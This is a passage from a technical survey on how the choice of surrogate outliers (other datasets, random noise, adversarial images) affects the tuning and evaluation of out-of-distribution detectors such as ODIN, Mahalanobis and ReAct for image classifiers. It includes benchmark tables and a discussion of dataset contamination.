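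$$\frac1J\sum_j \min_\theta m_j(\theta)\;\le\;\min_\theta \frac1J\sum_j m_j(\theta)\;\le\;\frac1J\sum_j m_j(\theta_i)$$

Matched tuning, where the surrogate and the test outliers come from the same dataset, estimates the left-hand side. The middle term is the best result possible with a single group of settings, and finding it would require all the test sets. A developer who tunes on one surrogate gets the right-hand side.

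An appendix by Liang and colleagues has the numbers to compare all three. They tuned ODIN on one outlier set and tested it on the others, using a DenseNet (a standard image-classification network) trained on CIFAR-10. Tuning on the five photographic sets gave only two values of $\varepsilon$, 0 for cropped LSUN scenes and 0.0014 for the other four, which include iSUN, another collection of scenes.

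| Test outliers | Softmax score | ODIN, tuned on the same set | ODIN, $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ | ODIN, $\varepsilon = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunken | 40.7% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 14.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| LSUN, shrunken | 33.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| iSUN, shrunken | 37.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 12.6% |
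| Mean FPR95 | 37.1% | 6.2% | 7.3% | 10.5% |

Matched tuning gives a mean of 6.2%, which no single setting in the table achieves. Tuning only on cropped LSUN gives 10.5%, which is still far better than the plain softmax score, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of tuning set appears unimportant. That conclusion is fair for these five sets, but all five contain ordinary photographs of objects or scenes, and three are made up of photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of outliers.

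### OD-test

Shafaei and colleagues built a test around a change of outliers. Their OD-test uses three datasets at a time:

- The *source* set supplies the ID data. The network trains on it.
- The *validation* set supplies the surrogate outliers. The method under test picks all its free parameters, including the threshold, to separate source images from these.
- The *target* set supplies outliers that the method has not seen. Accuracy on fresh source images and target images is the result.

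The softmax score's only free parameter is the threshold, while ODIN also has the temperature and $\varepsilon$. Source and target images count equally, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Shafaei and colleagues used six datasets as sources: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10 (96×96 photographs of objects). For each source, the possible outlier sets were the other five datasets, NotMNIST (letters in various typefaces) and two kinds of noise, which makes 48 pairs in all. They used 46, which is consistent with leaving out CIFAR-10 with STL-10 in both directions, since those two share nine of their ten classes. A source with eight outlier sets allows 8 × 7 = 56 ordered choices of a validation set and a target set, and a source with seven allows 42. Four sources had eight outlier sets and two had seven, which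 gives the 308 triplets of source, validation and target sets on which they tested every method.

For comparison, they also ran the conventional evaluation on the 46 pairs, fitting and testing each detector on the same outlier dataset. An ordinary binary classifier, trained to tell source images from validation outliers, was almost perfect in this evaluation and would have been the obvious detector to deploy based on it. But when tested on a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68% with either of the two network designs they tried.

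The other methods lost accuracy too, and in general those with more parameters to fit to the validation outliers were the most overrated. A threshold on the softmax score has one parameter, a linear classifier on the logits (another of the methods tested) has one weight per class, or 100 on CIFAR-100, and the binary classifier has millions.

ODIN was the best method on the larger and more varied photographs, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%. Measuring raw-pixel distance to the nearest training images worked as well as any other method on small greyscale images, but its accuracy fell towards chance on photographs with more pixels. A more accurate image classifier did not make a better detector on average. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready for use on high-dimensional images. They advised developers to gather the most varied surrogate outliers they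 can and to choose a method that is unlikely to overfit them.

Accuracy in OD-test suffers when the score ranks the target outliers badly or the threshold is in the wrong place. In the one-dimensional example, the far surrogate led to an accuracy of only 58% despite an AUROC of 92%. Many of the 308 triplets also have a far surrogate, such as noise or handwritten digits in place of unfamiliar photographs, so ODIN's modest accuracy may be due as much to the threshold as to $T$ and $\varepsilon$. The averages also give sensible and absurd surrogates equal weight, so a developer who chooses a surrogate with some care should do better than average.

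### Varying the surrogate with the threshold left out

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity*, adapted this test and measured AUROC instead of accuracy, so any loss must come from the score parameters. For each test set, they tuned the detector on every other outlier set in turn and averaged the results. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and a DenseNet, they had 13 outlier sets, so each test set had 12 surrogates. The sets ranged from scenes and food to greyscale letters and noise.

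The paper's *Supplementary Material* has the results for both kinds of tuning. The table shows AUROC with SVHN house numbers as the outliers. In each pair, the first number comes from tuning on SVHN itself and the second is the average over the other surrogates. Wide ResNet is another standard network design.

| ID data and network | Softmax score | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
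| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.4% | 91.6% → 80.2% | 96.5% → 68.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 79.8% | 93.5% → 83.1% | 98.0% → 86.7% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 90.3% | 95.1% → 89.8% | 98.9% → 82.9% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 94.4% | 93.3% → 90.5% | 99.3% → 98.6% | 99.5% |

In the top row, the Mahalanobis detector far outperforms the softmax score with matched tuning but does worse than it when tuned on other datasets. ODIN keeps only a fifth of its 14-point advantage. On CIFAR-10, ODIN averages slightly worse than the softmax score, which needs no tuning. The result is less favorable than the one in ODIN's own appendix because the surrogates here are much more varied and SVHN resembles few of them.

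The averages don't show how much the results depend on the surrogate. In the top row, the standard deviation is 29.7 points for the Mahalanobis detector, 5.9 for ODIN and 0.8 for the cosine score. The Mahalanobis detector's mean AUROC is 68.9%, so its standard deviation could be at most about 24 points if every AUROC were at least 50%. Some surrogates must therefore have made it worse than chance on SVHN, as in the example where the developer's surrogate had plainer shapes than the ID images.

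This fits how much tuning can change each detector's score. ODIN's two parameters can weaken its score but can do little to reverse it. The Mahalanobis detector's weighted sum over layers can reverse, because a layer whose distances are smaller for the surrogate than for ID data may receive a weight of the opposite sign. This does not always happen. In the bottom row, with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector lost less than a point, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A developer without samples of the real outliers cannot tell which case applies.

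No surrogate was best for detecting every out-of-distribution dataset. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, plotted the Mahalanobis detector's results for individual surrogates. To detect shrunken TinyImageNet images, the best surrogates included iSUN, shrunken LSUN and, less obviously, Gaussian noise. To detect Fashion-MNIST, the best were MNIST and NotMNIST, which are also small greyscale images on plain backgrounds. Tuning on adversarial examples gave similarly uneven results.

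#### A score with nothing left to tune

The cosine score in the table avoids the problem by having no settings that depend on outliers. If $f$ is the network's feature vector for an image and $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$, the score is

$$s(x)=1-\max_k \frac{w_k\cdot f}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}$$

The method treats an image as anomalous if its features have low cosine similarity to every class. The network has to be trained with this cosine in its output layer, multiplied by a scale factor that it predicts for each image, so the method can't be applied post hoc to a finished network. The changed layer also lowers classification accuracy, from 81.0% to 78.5% for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping an ordinary network for classification and using the modified one only for detection.

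The design also drew on outlier results. With a fixed scale factor, the best value the designers tried was 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100, so they let the network predict it. They also stopped penalising large weights in the last layer, which raised the AUROC on shrunken TinyImageNet from 91.3% to 95.8% for a CIFAR-100 network. These choices are a form of tuning too, but the designers made them once, so each user doesn't have to. SVHN played no part in the TinyImageNet comparison, and the high scores on it suggest that the design also works on other outliers.

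#### Black frames

Surrogate images can also differ from ID images in ways unrelated to their content. Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images distributed with ODIN's code, which many later papers reused, have a black frame two pixels wide. They think the frames were a mistake. With matched tuning on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the frames raised ODIN's AUROC on cropped LSUN from 87.9% to 94.7%.

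The frames did more harm when the images served as surrogates. The Mahalanobis detector averages 68.9% on SVHN with the corrected images, as shown in the top row of the table, but it averaged 62.0% when the surrogates included the framed versions. Only two of the 12 surrogates had changed, so if the other ten gave the same results in both runs, the frames lowered the results for those two by about 40 points each. Presumably the fitted weights favoured layers that respond to a dark border, which SVHN's images of house numbers don't have. ODIN's average changed by less than half a point.

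### Known classes among the outliers

A dataset chosen as unrelated can also contain in-distribution (ID) images. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background, and left unclear cases out of the count.

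| Outlier set | Share of images that are really ID |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

SSB-easy, SSB-hard and ImageNet-O all consist of classes from the full ImageNet collection that are missing from the usual thousand.

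Some of this contamination is *categorical*, meaning that a whole class of supposed outliers falls under an ID class. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. Other contamination is *incidental*, meaning that an image of something else happens to include an ID object. A picture of a table knife may include a plate, which is an ImageNet class, and the "striped" images in Textures often show zebras. Comparing class names misses many cases of both kinds. In the full ImageNet collection, "police dog" has no formal connection to "German shepherd", but most of its pictures show German shepherds.

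The consequences for tuning depend on what the developer optimises. Suppose a share $c$ of the surrogate images is really ID and gets the same distribution of scores as other ID images. The detector accepts these images whenever it doesn't raise a false alarm, so the measured miss rate is

$$(1-c)\times\text{true miss rate}+c\times(1-\text{false alarm rate})$$

A detector that catches every real outlier and has a 5% false alarm rate would have a measured miss rate of 57% on Places and 5% on OpenImage-O.

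The measured AUROC is $(1-c)\times\text{true AUROC}+c/2$. A true 95% would appear as 68% on Places, but the ranking of candidates would stay the same. The average of the false-alarm and miss rates changes in the same way, so the threshold that minimizes it also stays the same. This kind of contamination therefore worsens the measured results without changing which candidate or threshold is chosen, provided the surrogate set is big enough. Differences between candidates are multiplied by $1-c$, so on Places a developer would need roughly six times as many images to detect them as reliably.

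A rule that requires the detector to flag a fixed share of the surrogate performs much worse. To flag 95% of the Places images, even a perfect detector would have to flag 92% of those that contain ID objects, and about the same share of ordinary ID inputs.

Many real contaminants, however, differ from typical ID images in that the known object is small, partly hidden or in the background, and a stronger network is more likely to recognise it. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a flying fox, an unknown animal, in front of some oranges, a known class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the evaluation counted as a miss. A weaker one predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a detection. Tuning on such images could likewise favour settings that make a detector less responsive to small known objects.

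Removing the contaminated images lowered miss rates sharply, in some cases by more than half. The Mahalanobis detector improved more than the softmax score on all four datasets in that comparison, so contamination had hidden part of its advantage over softmax. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained in-distribution objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then assembled a clean set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They excluded anything that fits any reading of an ImageNet class, such as the Sumatran orangutan, because the class is called "orangutan" even though its Latin name refers to the Bornean species. They concluded that a clean and difficult outlier set has to be checked by hand, since an automatic filter good enough to replace this check would already be the detector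 that the set is meant to test.

Classes also overlap in the smaller benchmarks. TinyImageNet includes several breeds of dog and cat, and CIFAR-10 has a dog class and a cat class, so a developer who uses all of TinyImageNet as the surrogate for a CIFAR-10 detector tunes it to flag dogs and cats as unfamiliar.

### The current protocol

OpenOOD v1.5 replaced separate tuning for each test set with one fixed surrogate for each ID dataset. It tunes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 detectors on images from TinyImageNet, and ImageNet detectors on images from OpenImage-O, a set of photographs from a general web collection that human labellers judged to lie outside ImageNet's classes. Each detector keeps the same settings for every test set, which removes the worst fault of the older practice. OpenImage-O is also among the cleaner sets available, with 4.9% contamination.

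But the surrogate and the test outliers are still not independent. The benchmark uses different images for tuning and testing, but the tuning images come from TinyImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet. TinyImageNet is also one of the six test sets for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O is one of the five for ImageNet. On those test sets, tuning is still matched in the sense that the tuning and test images come from the same collection and were prepared the same way. This matters most for the near-OOD average on CIFAR, where TinyImageNet is one of only two test sets, alongside the other CIFAR dataset, and so makes up half the average.

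Of the remaining test sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is quite close to the TinyImageNet surrogate, since both contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals. House numbers, handwritten digits and textures are far from it. TinyImageNet has the advantage of being hard, and a hard surrogate is less likely to saturate, though it can still misdirect the score. Liang and colleagues measured a statistical distance between image sets and found that, of their five photographic outlier sets, shrunken TinyImageNet was the closest to CIFAR-100, at 0.09. Cropped LSUN was the farthest, at 0.43, though the black frames may account for part of that distance.

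For ImageNet the order is reversed. The surrogate, OpenImage-O, belongs to the easier far-OOD group, and settings tuned on it then have to work on the two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard. OpenImage-O is a general mixture, while more than half of NINCO's classes are species of animals, plants or fungi, many of them easy to confuse with a particular ImageNet class. Tuning on the easier set is riskier because many settings may score close to the maximum on it, which makes it hard to tell which is best.

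If the 41.6% of SSB-hard images that are really ID score like other ID images, no detector can have an AUROC above 79% on SSB-hard, however well it is tuned. A developer whose detector does well on OpenImage-O and poorly on SSB-hard might blame the surrogate when the test set is partly at fault.

Papers from 2026 have largely adopted this framework. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) follows the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol and sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. Its detector needs no training data, but it has two score parameters: a percentile that separates large activations from small ones, and the weight of a penalty. Setting the threshold on ID data does not determine either parameter.

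Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the benchmark's near-OOD and far-OOD groups. They make artificial outliers from the network's outputs on ID images, so they don't need an external surrogate. They define OOD data as data whose labels don't overlap with the training labels. That definition rules out categorical contamination if someone compares the labels' meanings and not just their names, but it doesn't exclude the image with the plate beside the table knife, because that image's only label is "table knife".

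## Noise images as the surrogate

Noise avoids the contamination problem, since an image of random pixels can't contain a plate or a zebra. A developer can also make as much of it as needed. However, papers use the name "Gaussian noise" for two different surrogates. In one, every pixel is an independent random draw, so the image shows nothing. In the other, the developer adds a random value to each pixel of an ID image, so the original picture is still there.

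The difference matters because, by the OpenOOD definition, a grainy or blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a dog classifier. A developer who tunes on such images favours settings that flag poor pictures of familiar objects, and those settings may or may not help detect unfamiliar objects in clear pictures.

### Tuning ReAct on random pixels

The best-known detector tuned on noise is *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), which drew every pixel from N(0,1), so its surrogate contains no photographs. Mondal and colleagues describe it that way too, but *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) cites *ReAct* as a precedent for adding noise to ID images, which is a different procedure.

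ReAct replaces each activation $h_i$ in the network's penultimate layer with $\min(h_i, c)$ before the last layer computes the logits. Sun and colleagues noticed that outliers often produce a few very large activations, which raise the logits and make the input look familiar. Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations. A familiar image gives 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and an outlier gives 3.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The sums are 2.4 and 3.6, so the outlier looks more familiar. With $c = 1$, the sums are 2.4 and 1.6, so the familiar image correctly scores higher.

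By default, ReAct then computes the energy score from the new logits,

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which is higher for inputs with small logits. This score has no parameters, which leaves only the clipping level to tune:

1. Record the activations for ID images. For each candidate percentile $p$, set $c$ to the value that $p$% of these activations fall below.
2. Score ID images and noise images with that $c$, and calculate the FPR95 on the noise.
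3. Keep the percentile with the lowest FPR95.

Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier and chose the 90th. They also published each percentile's results on real outliers, averaged over iNaturalist plants, Textures, and two scene datasets, SUN and Places.

| Clipping percentile | Clipping level $c$ | FPR95 on real outliers | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
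| No clipping | none | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.1% | 72.9% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7% | 1.2% |

The percentile chosen on noise was also the best of the seven on real outliers, but the choice did not need to be precise. In the table, every percentile from 80 to 99 beats no clipping by at least 13 points, and the 85th and 95th are within four points of the best. The noise only had to rule out heavy clipping, which is worse than no clipping. A crude surrogate is enough for a detector with one parameter and such a broad optimum. Mondal and colleagues likewise found that the choice of surrogate makes little difference for detectors with few parameters.

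Noise images also resemble real outliers in producing abnormally large activations, the one property that ReAct depends on. Sun and colleagues checked this and gave it as their reason for trusting noise. They suggest that batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales activations using averages from the training data, partly causes the large activations. Those averages are wrong for any other kind of input, whether it is a photograph of a plant or random pixels. Sun and colleagues could confirm the resemblance only because they had real outliers to compare with.

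One reason not to read too much into the match at the 90th percentile is that the test sets are contaminated. In the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected, 59.5% of the Places images contained known objects, but ReAct accepted only 34% of Places as ID. If the sample is representative, ReAct must have flagged as OOD at least 43% of the images with known objects, compared with 5% of ordinary ID images. The 90th percentile's lead of three or four points over the neighbouring percentiles may therefore partly reflect a tendency to flag images that contain known objects, such as hay in a hayfield.

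A percentile that works on average can also worsen detection of particular outliers. Sun and colleagues also used the 90th percentile for CIFAR-10, where clipping lowered the average FPR95 from 35.6% to 32.9% but raised the FPR95 on cropped LSUN scenes from 10.2% to 17.0%.

### Adding noise to ID images

Catalyst has a clipping percentile as well, but the best value moves around much more. The detector uses information that a network normally throws away. The last convolutional layer produces a small grid of activations for each of its channels, and the network averages each grid into a single number. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, clips these values at a level $c$ and adds them up over all channels. The sum $\gamma$ then multiplies an existing score. With the energy score, this gives

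$$s(x) = -\gamma(x)\,\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Hassan and colleagues set $c$ to a percentile of the ID activations, as in ReAct. To choose the percentile, they added noise from N(0, 0.2) to ID validation images and kept the value that best separated the noisy images from the clean ones.

This noise is mild. If the pixel values have unit variance and 0.2 is the standard deviation of the noise, a noisy image has a correlation of 0.98 with the original. If 0.2 is the variance, the correlation is 0.91. A person could easily recognise the object in either case. Cameras produce similar images in poor light, so a detector tuned to flag noisy images could raise false alarms at dusk.

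The percentiles that Hassan and colleagues report for ImageNet differ a lot between detectors and networks. Catalyst with the plain energy score uses 75 for every network. When they combined it with ReAct, the best value was 15 for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, 35 for MobileNet-v2 and 52 for DenseNet-121. They attribute the differences mainly to the number of channels, because $\gamma$ is a sum over channels. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 has four times as many channels as ResNet-34 and got the same percentile. Multiplying every score by a constant also doesn't change the ranking.

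A developer therefore can't copy the percentile from a similar network, and the choice depends more on the surrogate than it did for ReAct. Hassan and colleagues plotted a sensitivity curve for the version that uses channel maxima, with percentiles from 10 to 100 in steps of five. Like the ReAct table, the curve averages results over four sets of real outliers, so it shows how much the percentile matters but not how close the percentile chosen with noisy images comes to the best one.

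The test results at least rule out a disastrous choice. In Hassan and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ReAct alone had an average FPR95 of 30.8%, and adding Catalyst lowered it to 17.0%. The gains were much smaller when CIFAR-100 images were the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The researchers suspect that the network's features are too similar for the two datasets, in which case better tuning would not help much.

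They also tried adding $\gamma$ to the score instead of multiplying by it. At its best, this worked about as well, but on a ResNet-50 the best clipping level was at or below the first percentile. They rejected the additive version as too sensitive, which is a sensible precaution when a detector's settings are chosen on surrogate data.

### Mixed synthetic sets

A developer who doesn't trust one kind of noise can combine several kinds of artificial image. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for outlier exposure, and *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) reused their validation set, which has seven parts:

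- images with uniformly random pixels
- pixel-by-pixel arithmetic means of two ID images
- geometric means of two ID images
- ID images cut into 16 equal patches and reassembled in random order
- ID images with speckle noise
- ID images with shifted and reordered colour channels
- ID images with inverted colours

Only the uniform noise contains no ID content. The other six keep some statistics of real photographs and disturb the rest, so they are usually closer to the ID data.

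Using this set, Hendrycks and colleagues chose a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$ for the outlier term early on and kept it for all their image experiments, on the condition that classification accuracy barely changed. They had only one number to tune, and ID data constrained it, so tuning on this validation set could do little harm.

Synthetic images did much worse as training data. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on noise-distorted images as outliers, it quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Noise may still be acceptable for tuning a detector, even if it is useless for training one, because a clipping percentile can't memorise a pattern.

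In *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021) used a similar mixture for networks that can give an image several labels, such as "dog" and "car". Their set combined Gaussian noise, uniform noise, arithmetic and geometric means, and shuffled patches. They used it to tune ODIN over four temperatures and 21 values of the pixel shift $\varepsilon$, and the Mahalanobis detector over six values of $\varepsilon$.

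This tuning did almost nothing for ODIN. With a DenseNet, its AUROC matched that of the largest logit, a score with no parameters, to two decimal places on all three ID datasets. Part of the reason is that their version of ODIN passes each logit through a logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z/T})$, and takes the largest result. A higher logit gives a higher result at any temperature, so $T$ can't change the ranking of unshifted images. The identical results suggest that the tuning set $\varepsilon$ to zero or to a value too small to matter.

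The results did differ slightly with a ResNet-101 trained on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Tuned ODIN did slightly better than the largest logit on texture images, missing 12.2% of them compared with 14.6%. With the same settings, it did slightly worse on outliers from ImageNet, where its AUROC was 90.3% compared with 90.9%.

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on the ImageNet outliers was 89% with the DenseNet and 49% with the ResNet, although Wang and colleagues tuned both on the same kind of mixture. The two networks also have different features, so the tuning may not have caused the failure, but it didn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues' own detector, which adds up an energy score for each label and has nothing to tune, outperformed both on these outliers.

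Averaged images are also an odd choice of outliers for a multi-label network. Wang and colleagues define an outlier as an image that contains none of the known labels. The average of a dog photograph and a car photograph shows a faint dog and a faint car, so it is in-distribution by that definition. Shuffled patches have a milder version of this problem, because cutting a 256×256 image into 16 patches leaves squares of 64×64 pixels, which can contain a whole small object.

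### What random pixels leave out

Images with fully random pixels have no such ambiguity, but they lack nearly everything else that distinguishes one photograph from another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, which produces textures, edges and objects, while those in noise are independent. If each pixel has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of a $k \times k$ block of noise has standard deviation $\sigma/k$, or about 0.03 for 32×32 blocks and $\sigma = 1$. Averaged over blocks of this size, a noise image is almost plain grey, whereas a photograph still varies because one block shows sky and another grass.

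Tuning on noise therefore favours detectors that respond to the finest detail in an image. Real outliers such as unknown animals have normal fine detail but differ in shape, and noise provides no information about shape. The colour-and-shape example had the same problem. ReAct avoids it because its single parameter, unlike layer weights, can't shift emphasis from one feature to another.

More noise images don't add much variety either. Even a set of ten thousand samples only one very narrow kind of outlier, though it samples that kind precisely. A colour image of 224×224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each is drawn from N(0,1), the image's distance from the origin averages about 388, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. All the noise images therefore lie on a thin shell, and $\sigma$ sets its radius.

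The choice of $\sigma$ therefore matters, but Mondal and colleagues point out that the literature doesn't discuss it. They found that detection results vary significantly with the noise level, so a developer who tunes a detector on noise replaces one unknown setting with another. Very strong noise is likely to saturate, while very weak noise added to ID images is nearly indistinguishable from the ID data.

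Mondal and colleagues propose tuning the detector at several noise levels and comparing the results on freshly drawn noise. This protects against overfitting to particular noise images, but it can't show which level best represents real outliers. A developer who keeps the level at which the detector performs best will favour the noise that is easiest to detect.

### Detecting one kind of noise and missing another

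A detector's performance on one kind of noise does not reliably predict its performance on another. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on Gaussian noise and on Rademacher noise, in which every value is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The softmax score had an AUROC of 95% on the Gaussian images and 80% on the Rademacher ones. They also tested PixelCNN++, a generative model that assigns a probability to each image. Its AUROC was 100% on Gaussian noise, so validating on that noise alone would have missed its AUROC of 44% on Rademacher noise, which is worse than chance.

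Bitterwolf and colleagues systematically tested such cases to accompany NINCO, their hand-checked outlier set for ImageNet. Their *unit tests*, named after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of software, use 17 types of simple synthetic image, with 400 images of each. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

The table shows the FPR95 for some of the tests. ViT and ConvNeXt are modern network designs, here pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The ViM detector combines the logits with the penultimate-layer features. Each "single colour" image has one uniform colour, which varies from image to image.

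| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colour | Smooth noise | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% | 41.2% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% | 42.5% |
| ConvNeXt, softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

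With the ConvNeXt, ViM caught all the smooth noise but missed 41% of the Rademacher noise. It missed only two of the 400 single-colour images, yet it accepted every image that was entirely black, white or grey. A random sample of colours almost never exposes this failure, although a real camera produces a black image whenever someone leaves the lens cap on.

These failures are common among detectors that do well on photographs. ViM, the Mahalanobis detector and its variant, relative Mahalanobis, each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A score based on cosine similarity failed several tests on only seven networks.

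Success on the unit tests doesn't carry over to photographs either. The ViT with the Mahalanobis detector caught every image in the table and had the lowest average miss rate on NINCO of any combination. It still missed 98% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals, which the network tends to mistake for sea lions, and 84% of its doughnuts, which the network takes for bagels.

### Noise as a minimum check

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore leave the unit tests out of their average scores. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests next to the results on photographs, and a strong detector should fail none. If the tests were averaged in, good results on photographs could hide a complete failure on black images. The average would also improve when a detector lowered its miss rate on noise from 2% to 1%, which is of little use.

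The same reasoning applies to choosing settings. Instead of minimising the miss rate on noise, a developer can tune on a more realistic surrogate and reject any settings $\theta$ that fail a noise test:

$$\min_\theta\; \text{miss}_{\text{surrogate}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{miss}_j(\theta)\le 10\%\ \text{ for every noise type } j$$

The noise then doesn't affect the choice among settings that pass, so its lack of objects and textures can't skew the score. For such a coarse limit, 400 images per type are enough, since the standard error is 1.5 percentage points at a true miss rate of 10%.

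The check is worth running even when the main surrogate is much harder than noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of noise and other images without plausible local detail got slightly worse.

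## Adversarial examples as the surrogate

Developers can compute adversarial examples from their own ID data, so, as with noise, they need no outside dataset. Unlike random noise, an adversarial perturbation changes an image in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. If $J(x,y)$ is the classifier's loss on an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the perturbed image is

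$$x' = x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $\eta$, in whichever direction raises the loss. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses $\eta = 8/255$ for CIFAR, so each of an image's 3,072 colour values changes by 8 levels out of 255. The changes are hard to see, but their effects on the loss add up because each one pushes it upward. ODIN shifts pixels in the same way, but to lower the loss.

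### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), introduced the Mahalanobis detector and proposed FGSM images as one way to tune it. The detector works on a finished classifier. It records the network's features $f_\ell(x)$ at the end of each block of layers $\ell$, averaging every feature map over all positions in the image. From the training images it computes a mean for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

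$$\mu_{\ell,c}=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f_\ell(x_i),\qquad \Sigma_\ell=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)\big(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top}$$

The anomaly score at layer $\ell$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$d_\ell(x)=\min_c\,\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01. For an image 0.5 from the mean on both, the first feature adds $0.25/4 \approx 0.06$ to the squared distance and the second adds $0.25/0.01 = 25$.

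Two refinements follow. Like ODIN, the detector shifts the pixels before it takes the final measurement, here in the direction that reduces the distance:

$$\tilde x = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x d_\ell(x)\big)$$

The method then combines the layer distances in a weighted sum, $s(x)=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,d_\ell(\tilde x)$. Lee and colleagues tested the pixel shift and the layer weights on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the outliers. The distance at the last layer alone had an FPR95 of 45%. The pixel shift reduced this to 8%, the layer weights to 9%, and the two together to 4%. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 68%.

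The pixel shift works differently from ODIN's. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that a small shift changes the features of house numbers (the outliers) more than those of CIFAR-10 images (the ID data), so it makes the outliers look more like ID images. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the shift overshoots, and the distances of the house numbers grow rapidly while those of the ID images remain below their starting values. The shift did not help on other networks and datasets, so the best $\varepsilon$ depends on the outliers.

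### Real outliers or perturbed images

The means and covariances come from the training data, which leaves $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights to tune. Lee and colleagues fit the weights by logistic regression, which models the probability that an image is an outlier as

$$P(\text{outlier}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_\ell w_\ell\, d_\ell(\tilde x)\right)}}$$

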